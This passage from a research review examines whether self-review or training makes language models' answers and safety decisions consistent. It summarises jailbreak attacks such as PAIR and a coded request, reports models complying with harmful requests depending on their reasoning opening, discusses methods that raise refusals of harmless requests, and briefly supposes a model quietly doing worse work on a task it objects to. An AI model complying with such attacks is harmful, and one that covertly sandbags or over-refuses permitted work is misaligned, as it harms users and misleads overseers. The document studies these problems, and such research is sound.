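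The length of a reasoning trace is a poor measure of self-review because it includes first attempts, rejected approaches, checks and repetition in proportions that vary by task. In the traces that Kang and colleagues studied, most of the reasoning sometimes came before the first answer and sometimes after it. Comparing such traces by length would not distinguish a long search for a solution from a long series of rechecks.

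## Whether deliberation steadies moral and safety decisions

Most of the experiments so far used questions with a known answer, which a model can sometimes check for itself. A decision about whether to help with a risky request is usually harder to check. It is also closer to the ethical judgments that Herd argues people keep consistent by reviewing them.

A model can get a safety decision wrong by helping with something harmful or by refusing something harmless. A model that refuses everything is perfectly consistent but useless, so a gain in consistency is hard to interpret without the rates of both errors.

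### Training a model to reason about written rules

Herd's early example of deliberation was OpenAI's deliberative alignment. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) blame many earlier failures on two limits of safety training. Models had to respond immediately, even to difficult requests, and they had to infer the rules from labeled examples instead of reading the rules directly.

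The training starts with a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has seen no safety data. For each training request, the developers put the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy in the prompt, and the model writes its reasoning and an answer. A judge model that also has the policy filters out poor examples. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples. The model must cite rules that are no longer in the prompt, so it learns their content as well as how to apply them. Reinforcement learning follows, with the judge model's scores as the reward. At this stage the judge receives the request and the final answer but not the reasoning, according to BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety.

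OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a summary of the work, gives an example from the model o1. A user asks, in a simple letter-substitution code, how an adult website can take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, refers to the policy against helping people break the law, identifies the user's attempt to trick it, and refuses.

Much of this deliberation is reasoning before a first answer, not explicit review of an answer already written. Cao, Xu and colleagues train a model to draft an answer in its reasoning and then judge whether the draft is safe to send, a more literal form of review called "Answer-Then-Check".

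OpenAI reports that o1 resisted attempts to trick it better than GPT-4o and other leading models, while refusing fewer harmless requests. Those models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed. Ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, come closer to showing this. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues found that fine-tuning gives the model a strong starting tendency to reason about safety, and that reinforcement learning then refines the reasoning. Because both findings are about stages of training, they don't show what the fully trained model would do if it wrote no reasoning.

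Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Deliberative Alignment* that o1 did somewhat better on safety tests when it used more computation to reason about each answer. Training can't explain that gain, because the weights stayed the same. But each further improvement required multiplying the computation, and the tests didn't measure whether answers agreed between runs.

In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, a reader points out that a rule against causing some outcome doesn't determine what a model should do when an action has a small chance of causing it, or when every option breaks some rule. In such cases, a model can reason carefully from the same rules in two runs and still reach different decisions.

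### Reasoned refusals and direct refusals

Later studies compared ways of training open models. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote detailed safety rules modeled on OpenAI's. They either put the rules in the prompt or fine-tuned models on 500 examples of reasoning about them. They also tested a short rule with example cases, and trained models on a fixed refusal with no reasoning. The table shows how often PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it works, succeeded against each model.

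| Condition | Llama 3 8B (%) | Deepthought 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.4 | 84.0 |
| Detailed rules in the prompt | 78.3 | 55.8 |
| Short rule and cases in the prompt | 72.2 | 48.4 |
| Trained on direct refusals | 37.1 | 51.4 |
| Trained on reasoning about detailed rules | 38.0 | 79.9 |
| Trained on reasoning about cases | 30.5 | 78.6 |

Reasoning about rules in the prompt helped Deepthought, a reasoning model, but made Llama much easier to trick. Training on written reasoning helped Llama and did little for Deepthought. Direct refusals protected both models without any reasoning, but made them much less helpful because they then refused many harmless requests. Detailed rules in the prompt also made every model less helpful.

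In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the reasoning in training examples matters. They told a model that a request was harmful and that it should refuse, kept the responses that a safety classifier accepted, and trained the model to give those responses without the instruction. In an ablation, they removed the reasoning from the refusals but kept it in the answers to harmless requests. The table shows the average of three rates of harmful responses and one rate of refusing harmless requests, so lower is better.

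| Model | Before training | Trained with reasoning | Trained with reasoning removed from refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 43.7 | 29.5 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 39.1 | 19.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.2 | 29.6 | 27.0 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, training on refusals without reasoning produced no overall improvement. The smallest model did slightly better without the reasoning. Lee and colleagues suggest that switching between thinking on harmless requests and not thinking on harmful ones may have disrupted the larger models. Where the reasoning helped, it may have done so by changing the weights or by leading the trained model to write more reasoning, and the ablation can't distinguish between these explanations.

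*Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) offers some support for self-review at the time of use. Its method has a model consider rules about behavior, then rules about safety, and then revise the whole. Removing the revision step lowered the score, but that step also gave the model extra computation, which may explain the difference.

None of these comparisons measured agreement between runs. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, came closer. They trained six models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on safety reasoning written by other models, then sampled eight responses to each harmful request. Many of the requests that got an unsafe response in a single sample got a safe one more than half the time. So the models were still quite inconsistent between runs after the training, and majority voting on whether to comply would have prevented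 many of the failures.

The unsafe responses also resembled the behavior of the model before this training, and the model's internal activity at the end of them was closer to that of the original model. Choosing whichever of eight responses was least similar to the original model reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average across three tests, while choosing at random made almost no difference. Choosing the response in which the model was most certain increased successful attacks by 46% to 87%. The training had apparently added a safer tendency without removing the old one, and chance partly determined which one a given run followed.

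### Predicting refusals from the first thinking token

If deliberation determines a model's decision, the decision should be hard to predict before deliberation starts. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this on four open reasoning models with about 7 to 20 billion parameters, using 2,500 harmful requests, many written to trick models, and several thousand harmless ones that look dangerous. They trained a probe to predict whether the final response would refuse the request, based on the model's internal activity at the first token of its thinking.

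The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliant response, so guessing would score 0.5. The first token's text predicted refusal far less well. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end, so the models seem to become strongly inclined to refuse or comply as they finish processing the request.

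A predictable decision can still vary between runs. Suppose a model refuses half of its prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A probe that identifies only which half a prompt belongs to will have an AUROC of 0.90, well within the reported range. The model's agreement rate is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so nearly one pair of runs in five would give different decisions.

Ri and colleagues also measured how far the start of a reasoning trace settles the decision. They wrote eight traces for each prompt, cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final responses from each cut. If q is the share of those eight responses that refuse, then:

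continuation variance = average of 4q(1 − q) over the eight traces

Continuation variance is 0 if all responses from the same opening agree and 1 if they split evenly. Sets of eight coin flips would average 0.875, because many wouldn't split evenly. In all four models, continuation variance was below 0.2 after a fifth of the trace, and it fell further with longer openings. Corrected for the small samples, a value of 0.2 means that two responses from the same opening agree about 89% of the time.

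Ri and colleagues conclude that later thinking mostly continues in the direction set by the opening. But each time its thinking was cut off, the model seems to have given its final response immediately. Low variance at a cutoff shows that the responses at that point agree, but more thinking could still have reversed them all.

Low variance after a fixed opening also doesn't rule out variation between openings. Suppose half of a model's openings always lead to refusal and the other half always lead to compliance. Continuation variance is then zero, but two fresh runs agree only half the time. If p is the refusal rate for the prompt over all openings:

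4p(1 − p) = continuation variance + 4 × (variance of q between openings)

An agreement rate depends on the whole of the left side, and continuation variance is only one part of it.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, sampled five reasoning traces for each request, and sampled five responses from each trace. In all four models, responses varied much less once the trace was fixed. For some prompts, responses split about evenly between refusal and compliance across traces but hardly varied within any one trace.

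In one case, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was asked for instructions on identity theft. When its reasoning trace began with "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", it almost always complied, with an average score of 0.98 on a scale from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. When the trace began by noting that someone was asking how to do it, the model refused all 15 times. The same openings had a similar effect on another model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so both models may have learned the association from the same source.

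Yamaguchi and colleagues then examined 32 prompts per model whose outcomes depended strongly on the trace. In the distilled model, variation in the outcome fell sharply within the first few sentences. In GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, it fell gradually over the trace. That could mean the training spreads the decision over more of the reasoning, but the two models differ in many other ways, and these prompts were unusual by design.

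### What thinking changes in a safety decision

Ri and colleagues compared the same four models with thinking on and off, sampling 32 responses to each request in each mode. The majority decision stayed the same for between 70% and 97% of requests. With thinking on, three models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS 20B refused both more often, so no model improved on both.

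The result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that reasoning about rules reduces both kinds of error, especially since GPT-OSS 20B was trained to reason this way. But OpenAI compared o1 with other models, while Ri and colleagues compared each model with itself. A model could benefit from training on safety reasoning and still gain little from writing the reasoning out.

These majority decisions are weak evidence about consistency. If thinking raised a prompt's refusal rate from 55% to 95%, the majority decision would stay the same, but the agreement rate would rise from about 0.51 to 0.91. Ri and colleagues also looked at smaller shifts in the refusal rate and again found no broad improvement on both kinds of request, but they did not report how often two runs agreed when thinking was on.

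Ri and colleagues' study of individual sentences is closer to a test of explicit review. Three other language models labeled each sentence in a sample of traces as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance, or neither. Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a swing between the two. For each swing, the researchers sampled 100 final responses from just before it and 100 from just after.

Between 71% and 92% of the swings had no significant effect. About three quarters came when at least 95% of responses already reached the same decision. The swings that had a significant effect nearly always moved the decision in the direction the text suggested, but there was only about one of these for every 5 to 11 traces. Kang and colleagues similarly found that most reflection in mathematics leaves the answer unchanged.

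Asking for more review mostly made the models more cautious. One method, SafeRemind, detects when a model's next-word predictions suddenly become more certain. It then inserts "Wait, let me think again" and a question about whether the request is harmful, up to three times per response. The table shows its effects in tests by Ri and colleagues.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, before → after (%) | Harmless requests refused, before → after (%) |
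|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 86.9 → 80.8 | 6.0 → 11.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 70.6 → 32.5 | 21.2 → 44.9 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 47.3 → 33.3 | 38.5 → 70.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 26.5 → 21.3 | 44.9 → 49.2 |

With this method and two similar ones, decisions usually swung less often. A reminder early in the reasoning trace probably works much like a cautious opening, which the model then continues. On some prompts, the reminder may well raise the agreement rate, but only by making the model refuse most of the time.

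Training had a similar drawback. When Ri and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with the method of Lee and colleagues, the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 86.9% to 30.9%, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 6.0% to 44.6%. Lee and colleagues had reported a rise from only 0.4% to 1.2% for the same model. The two studies trained for different lengths of time, but the choice of test probably matters more. Lee and colleagues used harmless requests that the untrained model almost never refused, while Ri and colleagues chose harder ones.

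### Moral judgments with and without thinking

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five newer and larger models on 100 moral scenarios, each with a yes-or-no verdict. Each model ran three times per scenario in an instant mode and a thinking mode. Ten scenarios appeared in two wordings. Another ten appeared in three versions that changed a detail such as someone's nationality, age or religion, and Madur counted a set of three as inconsistent if its verdicts differed.

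| Model | Wordings that matched, instant → thinking (of 10) | Inconsistent sets, instant → thinking (of 10) | Verdicts that changed with thinking (%) | Average thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 → 9 | 1 → 1 | 1 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 → 9 | 2 → 1 | 6 | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 → 9 | 1 → 1 | 1 | 532 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10 → 9 | 3 → 1 | 8 | 912 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 10 → 10 | – | 9 | 2,639 |

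The models were already so consistent between paraphrases that thinking could hardly make them more consistent. This fits the training view, since the consistency was there before any visible deliberation. Consistency between demographic versions improved with thinking for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek. Madur reports improvement in three model families in the abstract but names only these two in the detailed results. By elimination, the third would be Qwen.

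Each test has ten items, so each change in the table reflects one or two scenarios. The largest change is DeepSeek's drop from three inconsistent sets to one. If only two sets changed, both would move in the same direction half the time by chance, so the drop is weak evidence that thinking helps. The single paraphrase pair that Claude and DeepSeek each lost is no better evidence that thinking does harm.

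The amount of thinking also varied widely between models. Claude's thinking averaged 33 tokens, only a sentence or two, so its results are a poor test of deliberation. Gemini's "instant" setting still allowed a little thinking.

Madur also found that the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten when the models thought, on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed in instant mode. But Madur picked those scenarios because of the earlier disagreement, so some rise was likely even if thinking had no effect. Over all 100 scenarios, agreement hardly changed. Agreement between models is also different from consistency within one model, since each model could be perfectly consistent while disagreeing with the rest.

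Thinking changed the ethical theory a model named as the basis for its verdict more often (9% to 19% of scenarios) than it changed the verdict itself (1% to 9%). One explanation is that models settle on a verdict and then find a justification. However, the theory also varied more than the verdict between runs in the same mode, so the difference is partly ordinary noise.

Yes-or-no verdicts on short scenarios also can't show whether a model's moral views affect its work on long tasks. Suppose a model objects to the stated purpose of a coding task and quietly does it worse than a matched task with a different purpose. A count of verdicts would miss this hidden objection. If the objection is reasonable, treating the two tasks differently can be consistent, because the purpose is relevant, but the model should then refuse openly.

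### Whether an early decision is a stable one

An early decision could reflect a stable trained disposition, or it could mean the model didn't really think about a request that needed thought. Ri and colleagues accept that deciding early isn't a flaw when a request is clear. A model should refuse to help with an obvious crime every time, and it shouldn't need several paragraphs of reasoning to do so.

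A model with a stable disposition should make the same decision whichever opening it samples. In the study by Yamaguchi and colleagues, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 8B did so on some requests, refusing them in every response across all five traces. The distilled model also decided early on the identity-theft request, but its decision depended on the wording of one sentence. Pathmanathan and Huang found failures on prompts where most other runs were safe, so the model's disposition was not stable there either. On such prompts, the model has no settled policy and does too little deliberation to make up for that.

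A stable disposition can still be bad. In tests by Ri and colleagues, Qwen3 8B answered about 87% of the harmful requests. If every request had the same chance of being answered, two runs on the same request would agree about 77% of the time, nearly always on the wrong decision to answer. Agreement would be higher if the chances differed between requests. This model had the most to gain from deliberation, but swings that changed its decision occurred in only about one in ten traces.

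These findings come from open models of moderate size, and larger models may deliberate more. The models Madur tested were mostly much larger, and their moral verdicts rarely changed when they thought, but all five already agreed on most of the scenarios. On questions that easy, a model will give the same answer whether it deliberates well or not at all.

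## How an experiment could separate review from training

Most of the studies so far varied either a model's training or what it wrote when answering, and few measured agreement between runs. The study by He and colleagues came close to varying both, because it tested each model with and without a revision pass. But it measured correctness, and the models were told whether their first answer was right. To explain consistency, an experiment needs to cross several kinds of training with several ways of answering and compare the agreement rates.

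### Three kinds of training and five ways to answer

The experiment uses three versions of one model. The first gets no consistency training, but it should still get some fine-tuning on its own ordinary answers, as in Chua and colleagues' control, because any fine-tuning can change how a model answers.

The second version learns to answer consistently from examples that contain no review. The penalty term that Pres and colleagues describe would suit this because it scores only how well the answers fit together. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) suggests that such training can work without an answer key. In that study, a system that looks up documents was rewarded for giving similar answers to paraphrases of a question. Its accuracy on a trivia test was 51.5%, compared with 42.0% without the training. The proposed explanation is that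 correct answers recur across paraphrases more often than invented ones do. This doesn't hold for errors a model makes consistently, so the experiment must also measure accuracy.

The third version gets the same questions and consistency reward, but its training examples include reviews. Both trained versions should get the same number of training tokens, as in Kang and colleagues' experiment on the amount of review in training traces.

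The second version might lose the ability to review because its training includes no review examples. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) studies how small reasoning models can stop writing out their reasoning after fine-tuning on examples that lack it. If the second version lost the ability to review, review would look useless for a reason unrelated to consistency, so researchers should check throughout training that this version still writes reviews when asked.

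At answer time, each version works on a question until it states a candidate answer. The software stops the trace there. In the baseline condition, the model gives its final answer immediately. In the main condition, it reviews the candidate answer first. Three further conditions help to explain any effect of that review:

| Control condition | What a comparison with real review tests |
|---|---|
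| Neutral text of the same length, then a final answer | Whether the review's content matters, or only the extra tokens |
| A review written for another question, then a final answer | Whether the review must be about this question, or whether a critical tone and format are enough |
| Independent solutions with the same total number of tokens, then a majority vote | Whether the tokens would do more good as fresh attempts |

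The first four conditions can all continue from the same traces, so luck in the first attempt can't explain differences between them. But the agreement rate requires answers from separate traces, because two continuations of one trace, as in Ri and colleagues' continuation variance, share an opening. The design also leaves any revision before the candidate answer in place, so it measures only review of an answer the model has already reached.

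### A worked example

Suppose the simplest four cells of the experiment gave these agreement rates. The numbers are invented.

| | No review | Review |
|---|---|---|
| No consistency training | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Consistency training | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Review raises agreement by 0.08 in the model without consistency training and by 0.02 in the model with it. Training raises agreement by 0.20 when neither model reviews its answer and by 0.14 when both do. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of review:

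(0.82 − 0.80) − (0.68 − 0.60) = −0.06

A negative interaction means that the effects of review and training partly overlap, so using both adds less than the sum of what each adds alone.

The total gain, from 0.60 to 0.82, is 0.22. If review is added first, it accounts for 0.08 of the gain and training for 0.14. If training is added first, it accounts for 0.20 and review for 0.02. Review's share is therefore 36% or 9%, depending on the order. Averaging the two orders gives 0.05 for review and 0.17 for training, but this average is only a convention for dividing credit. For a developer deciding whether to add review to a model that already has the training, the relevant gain is 0.02.

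Part of the interaction comes from the scale. Agreement can't exceed 1, so a model that already agrees with itself 80% of the time has less room to improve. Review removes 20% of the disagreement in the first model (from 0.40 to 0.32) and 10% in the second (from 0.20 to 0.18). If it had removed 20% in both, the last cell would be 0.84 and the interaction would still be −0.04. Researchers should report all four rates, because readers can't tell from the interaction alone how much of it comes from the scale.

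### What the three views predict

The views make different predictions about the larger set of cells:

| Comparison of agreement rates | Review view | Training view | Extra-attempts view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review against no review, without consistency training | Large gain | Small gain | Gain |
| Review against no review, with consistency training | Large gain | Almost no gain | Gain if runs still differ |
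| Consistency training against none, without review | Small gain | Large gain | No clear prediction |
| Real review against another question's review | Real review higher | Little difference | Real review higher if it prompts a new attempt |
| Review against a vote using the same tokens | Review higher | No clear prediction | Vote as high or higher |

The invented numbers favor the training view, since training alone produces most of the gain. They don't test the extra-attempts view. If the first model reached an agreement rate of 0.70 by voting with the same number of tokens, its rate of 0.68 with review would no longer be a reason to prefer review.

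The version trained on review examples can also be tested with and without a written review. If its answers agree just as often without one, training has moved the benefit of revision into the first attempt, as He and colleagues found for accuracy. If agreement is high only when it writes a review, the model learned how to review.

Testing the models on topics outside the consistency training would separate the views further. The researchers might train on school mathematics and trivia, then test on scheduling, contract questions and moral decisions. Suppose the four cells were then 0.60, 0.68, 0.65 and 0.75, in the same order as before. Training alone would add only 0.05, and review would add 0.10 to the trained model. That would support the claim that review can handle situations nobody prepared the model for. If the trained model instead scored about 0.79 without review and 0.81 with it,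 that would show that the trained disposition carries over. Every version shares the same pretraining, so a topic only needs to be new to the consistency training.

*Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) used a split of this kind. It trained models only on GSM8K questions, then tested them on science questions and harder mathematics in several languages. Its consistency analysis, with 32 samples per question, covers school-level problems like those used in training. The crossed experiment would need the same measurements on the unfamiliar topics.

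### Experiments that already cross the two

In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) ran a small version of the crossed design. They trained tiny models, with 1 to 16 million parameters, to multiply whole numbers or solve sudoku puzzles step by step. Some models also learned to label each step as right or wrong. When these models solved problems, the software either ignored the labels or made the model retry steps it had labeled wrong.

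Learning to review steps by labeling them made the two smaller models much better at multiplication, even when the software ignored the labels. The largest model gained nothing from a single label per step, but more detailed labels helped it multiply longer numbers than it had trained on. Using the labels at answer time generally raised accuracy further, except in some of the smallest models, which rejected too many correct steps.

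Yu and colleagues also prove when the retries help, in a simplified model with no limit on attempts. Let e₋ be the chance of rejecting a correct step and e₊ the chance of accepting a wrong one. Checking raises accuracy exactly when:

e₋ + e₊ < 1

A checker that rejects steps at random has e₋ + e₊ = 1 and leaves accuracy unchanged, however many extra attempts it causes. In this setting, the benefit therefore comes from telling right steps from wrong ones, not from retrying itself. The result doesn't cover voting, and real models have limited attempts. The experiments measured accuracy, so their results can't be used to fill in a table of agreement rates.

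Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, filled in all four cells for larger models, again measuring accuracy. They studied three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters that can answer with a thinking mode on or off. Further training with the mode off made the models better at competition mathematics with it off. Liu and Honavar asked how much of this gain came from the models reverting to thinking even with the mode off.

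The researchers first measured the average difference in internal activity between the two modes before the training. Adding this difference to the activity of an untrained model pushes it towards thinking, and subtracting it from a trained model pushes it back. This let them estimate how accurate the untrained model would be with the trained model's level of thinking, and how accurate the trained model would be with the untrained model's level. In the nine cases where training had both raised accuracy and moved the model towards thinking, pushing the trained model back removed between 42% and 79% of the accuracy gain. A push of the same size in a random direction changed almost nothing.

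The order of the calculation mattered less than in the invented table because the average size of the interaction between weights and thinking was only 2.6 percentage points. The order still mattered for one model, Qwen3-4B, where the part of the gain credited to thinking would be about a quarter smaller if the researchers added thinking to the old weights instead of removing it from the new ones.

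Thinking in this experiment includes first attempts and planning as well as review, and one direction in a model's internal activity may not capture all of it. The result still points to a risk in the crossed design. A model that has learned to write more reasoning with its thinking mode off would raise the value in the "training only" cell, and researchers could mistake written review for a silent disposition. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from separate experiments on reinforcement learning. Some earlier evidence for the training view, such as the single-pass results of Huang, Gao and colleagues with Qwen3, is open to the same doubt because their model also ran with its thinking mode off.

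### Direct answers that contain reasoning

Models often still do a good deal of thinking with their thinking mode switched off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens on AIME 2024 with the mode off and 11,394 with it on.

Researchers usually measure the benefit of written reasoning, or chain-of-thought, by comparing a model's accuracy when it reasons with its accuracy when asked for the answer alone. The model may reason in the second case too, which can distort the comparison. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this distortion in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. In 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing stopped the model from reasoning when asked for the answer alone.

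Ariel and colleagues compared this requested answer with a forced one. To force an answer, they started the model's reply with the opening of an answer box and allowed at most 16 more tokens. They tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode off on 398 competition mathematics questions. Chain-of-thought scored 2.7 points higher than requested answers and 16.0 points higher than forced ones. The model had written more than 16 tokens in 79% of its requested answers. If those long answers are as good as full reasoning, only the other 21% could improve with chain-of-thought, which predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the observed 2.7.

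Even when told not to show any working under any circumstances, 29 open models gave long answers about a third of the time. In about one pair of models in five, which model gained more from reasoning depended on whether answers were requested or forced. The crossed experiment compares the three trained versions. If training changes how often a model reasons without being asked, requesting answers instead of forcing them could reverse the result.

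Forcing the answer is safer for the "no review" condition, but starting a model's reply and cutting it off can change how some models answer. Researchers should use both forced and requested direct answers, and report how often the requested ones were longer than asked. Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. The full experiment needs open weights anyway, because it involves training the model.

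A model may still reason even at a low reasoning setting. Kassis planned to vary how much Gemini 3.8 Flash reasoned in *Scientific Agents* (2026), a test of long instructions for AI agents. The provider rejected the high setting and still returned reasoning tokens at the minimal one. Kassis therefore reported a comparison of requested settings, not of reasoning with no reasoning.

The same study shows how technical failures can look like an effect. On one science test, the model answered correctly on the first request 54.0% of the time with a short prompt and 71.6% with a long one. Most of the gap came from dropped connections, which were more common with the short prompt. After retries, the accuracies were 71.4% and 72.2%. A crossed experiment compares texts of very different lengths, so researchers should retry failed requests in every condition and count them separately from wrong answers.

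### Control texts that change the answer

Cutting a review out of a reasoning trace changes the trace's format as well as its content, so the cut alone cannot show what effect the content had. To control for this, *Why2Speak* (2026) replaced the second half of a model's reasoning with neutral text of the same length. With that control, the content of the reasoning had a measurable but modest effect on the model's decisions about whether to intervene.

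Neutral text can itself affect accuracy. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that filler with no information about the problem could make models more accurate than they were with no reasoning. The benefit depended on the type of filler, the prompt and the task. Qwen3.5-397B, a large model, scored close to zero on arithmetic with every type of filler. A filler that helps the model would make the content of review look less useful than it is, while one that confuses the model would make that content look more useful.

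The safest approach is to use several fillers. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), a study of persuasion between AI agents, replaced a model's thinking with padding tokens, random tokens, a repeated sentence, or another model's thinking on the same question. Wang and Reid used fluent text with no reasoning, which is closer in style to an ordinary review. If real review outperforms all of these, the choice of filler probably doesn't explain the result.

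Researchers who use reviews taken from other questions could match them in length to the reviews they replace, as Kassis did with instructions. One control in that study gave the agent instructions for an unrelated profession, chosen to be as close as possible in length to the right ones, and the median difference was 0.05%. Researchers could also match the reviews on whether they end by accepting or rejecting an answer.

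A review from another question may also end with that question's answer, which the model could copy. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, shows that this effect can be strong in a 3-billion-parameter model. Studies often test which parts of a reasoning trace matter by inserting errors and measuring the loss of accuracy. In Garcia's test, errors in the last third of a solution lowered accuracy by 76 points. When Garcia removed the line stating the final answer but kept all the reasoning, the loss was only 4 points, so the first test had mostly measured whether the model could read off the answer.

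Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. Accuracy fell to zero or close to it in models with about 7 billion parameters. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, followed the wrong answer 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did so only about 1% of the time. This complicates the crossed design, because small models take the least compute to train in three versions but are the most likely to copy a supplied answer.

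The remedy is to run each review twice, once as written and once without any statement of the answer. If real review raises agreement only when it states an answer, the final step is mostly copying. The review may still have helped choose that answer, so this result would not show that its reasoning had no effect. Garcia also recommends testing how well models answer from the question alone, since a model that can answer without the trace will look unaffected by changes to the trace.

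### What current benchmarks measure

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the more demanding tests of reliability, with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four. Questions in the same family require the same skill but may have different answers. Each model answered every question six times.

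The main score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four runs each, or 16 correct answers in a row. For one question with c correct answers out of six, the chance that four of those runs, drawn without replacement, are all correct is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. A question with five correct runs scores 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of the scores of its four questions. The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the family score.

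That drop can occur without any inconsistency between runs. A model that always fails the same 12 questions and always gets the other 532 right has an accuracy of 97.8%, but if the 12 questions are in different families, its family score is 91.2%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, comes close to this pattern, with an accuracy of 97.8% and a family score of 92.4%. Its chance of being right at least once in four runs was 97.9%, and its chance of being right in all four was 97.5%, so almost all its failures were repeatable. Weaker models varied more between runs. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in every run.

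More thinking raised the family score of Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 35.3% to 67.6%. Kelly and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly raises the reliability floor, not the ceiling. But their measure of the ceiling counts a family as solved if any of 16 runs succeeds, so it was close to 100% even with little thinking and could hardly rise. The family score also goes up when a model knows more answers. The result is good evidence that thinking makes a model more reliably correct, but weaker evidence that it makes its answers agree with each other.

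The stricter score in *BrainBench* has a similar limit, but it shows that accuracy and reliability can rank models differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right more often than GPT-5.4 (74.3% against 70.7%), but Tang's figures imply that it was right every time on fewer questions (58.0% against 63.0%). Extended thinking raised two models' accuracy by about 3 points but lowered it in some categories. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 20 points in one category, which is equivalent to losing one question because each category has five.

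*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents CorrectBench, which tests 11 self-correction methods on seven sets of questions about common sense, mathematics and programming. Self-Refine raised average accuracy across several models from 18.6% to 40.7% on the science test GPQA, while Reflexion without outside tools lowered it from 86.5% to 67.6% on the mathematics test GSM8K. DeepSeek-V3, classified in the study as a reasoning model, gained little from further correction.

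These results don't directly measure agreement, because the benchmark scores only correctness. The large GPQA gain is also suspicious. That test normally offers four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A starting score below that may be due to badly formatted answers that the second pass fixed. Each set has only about 100 questions, so a single model's score near 80% is uncertain by about 8 points either way.

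Prefix consistency directly measures whether a model's answers agree, but only between attempts that share an opening. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces three quarters of the way through, had the model write the rest again, and checked whether it reached the same answer. Correct answers recurred more often than wrong ones for all five models on all four tests. With GPT-OSS-120B on a set of science olympiad questions, correct answers recurred 66.0% of the time, compared with 22.3% for wrong ones.

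Iwase and colleagues use this difference to improve majority voting by giving more weight to answers that reappear. Suppose a question has only two possible answers. When the rewritten trace switches answers, each answer gets one equal vote and the two cancel out. In a large vote, the correct answer therefore wins if:

p × 0.660 > (1 − p) × 0.223

With these rates, the correct answer wins whenever p, the chance that a single run is correct, is above about 0.25. Under ordinary voting, p must be above 0.50. Across the tests, the method matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. In the crossed design, it would be a stronger baseline for judging review than ordinary voting.

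This measure of consistency has two weaknesses. A trace cut at three quarters may already state an answer, which the model can copy, as in Garcia's tests. Cutting the trace just before the first candidate answer would reduce the copying. The measure also misses differences between openings, as continuation variance does, and detecting those requires fresh runs.

### A benchmark that keeps accuracy and agreement apart

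A suitable benchmark would combine parts of these tests. Each question should appear in about four wordings, with ten runs of each. The benchmark would then compare the agreement rate between runs with the same wording to the rate between runs with different wordings. If the first rate is 0.80 and the second 0.74, changing the wording lowers agreement by 0.06 beyond ordinary variation between runs. Much of this effect would not appear in average accuracy, as Faghih and colleagues found.

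Linked questions, such as when a train arrives and how long someone at the station will wait for it, need a different rule. The benchmark should count two answers as consistent if they fit together, even if both are wrong.

Some questions should look almost the same as the originals but have different answers. Otherwise, a model could score well on paraphrases by ignoring the wording. In *Humanity's First Exam*, about 8% of wrong answers came from models solving the familiar version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise instead of reading the changed detail.

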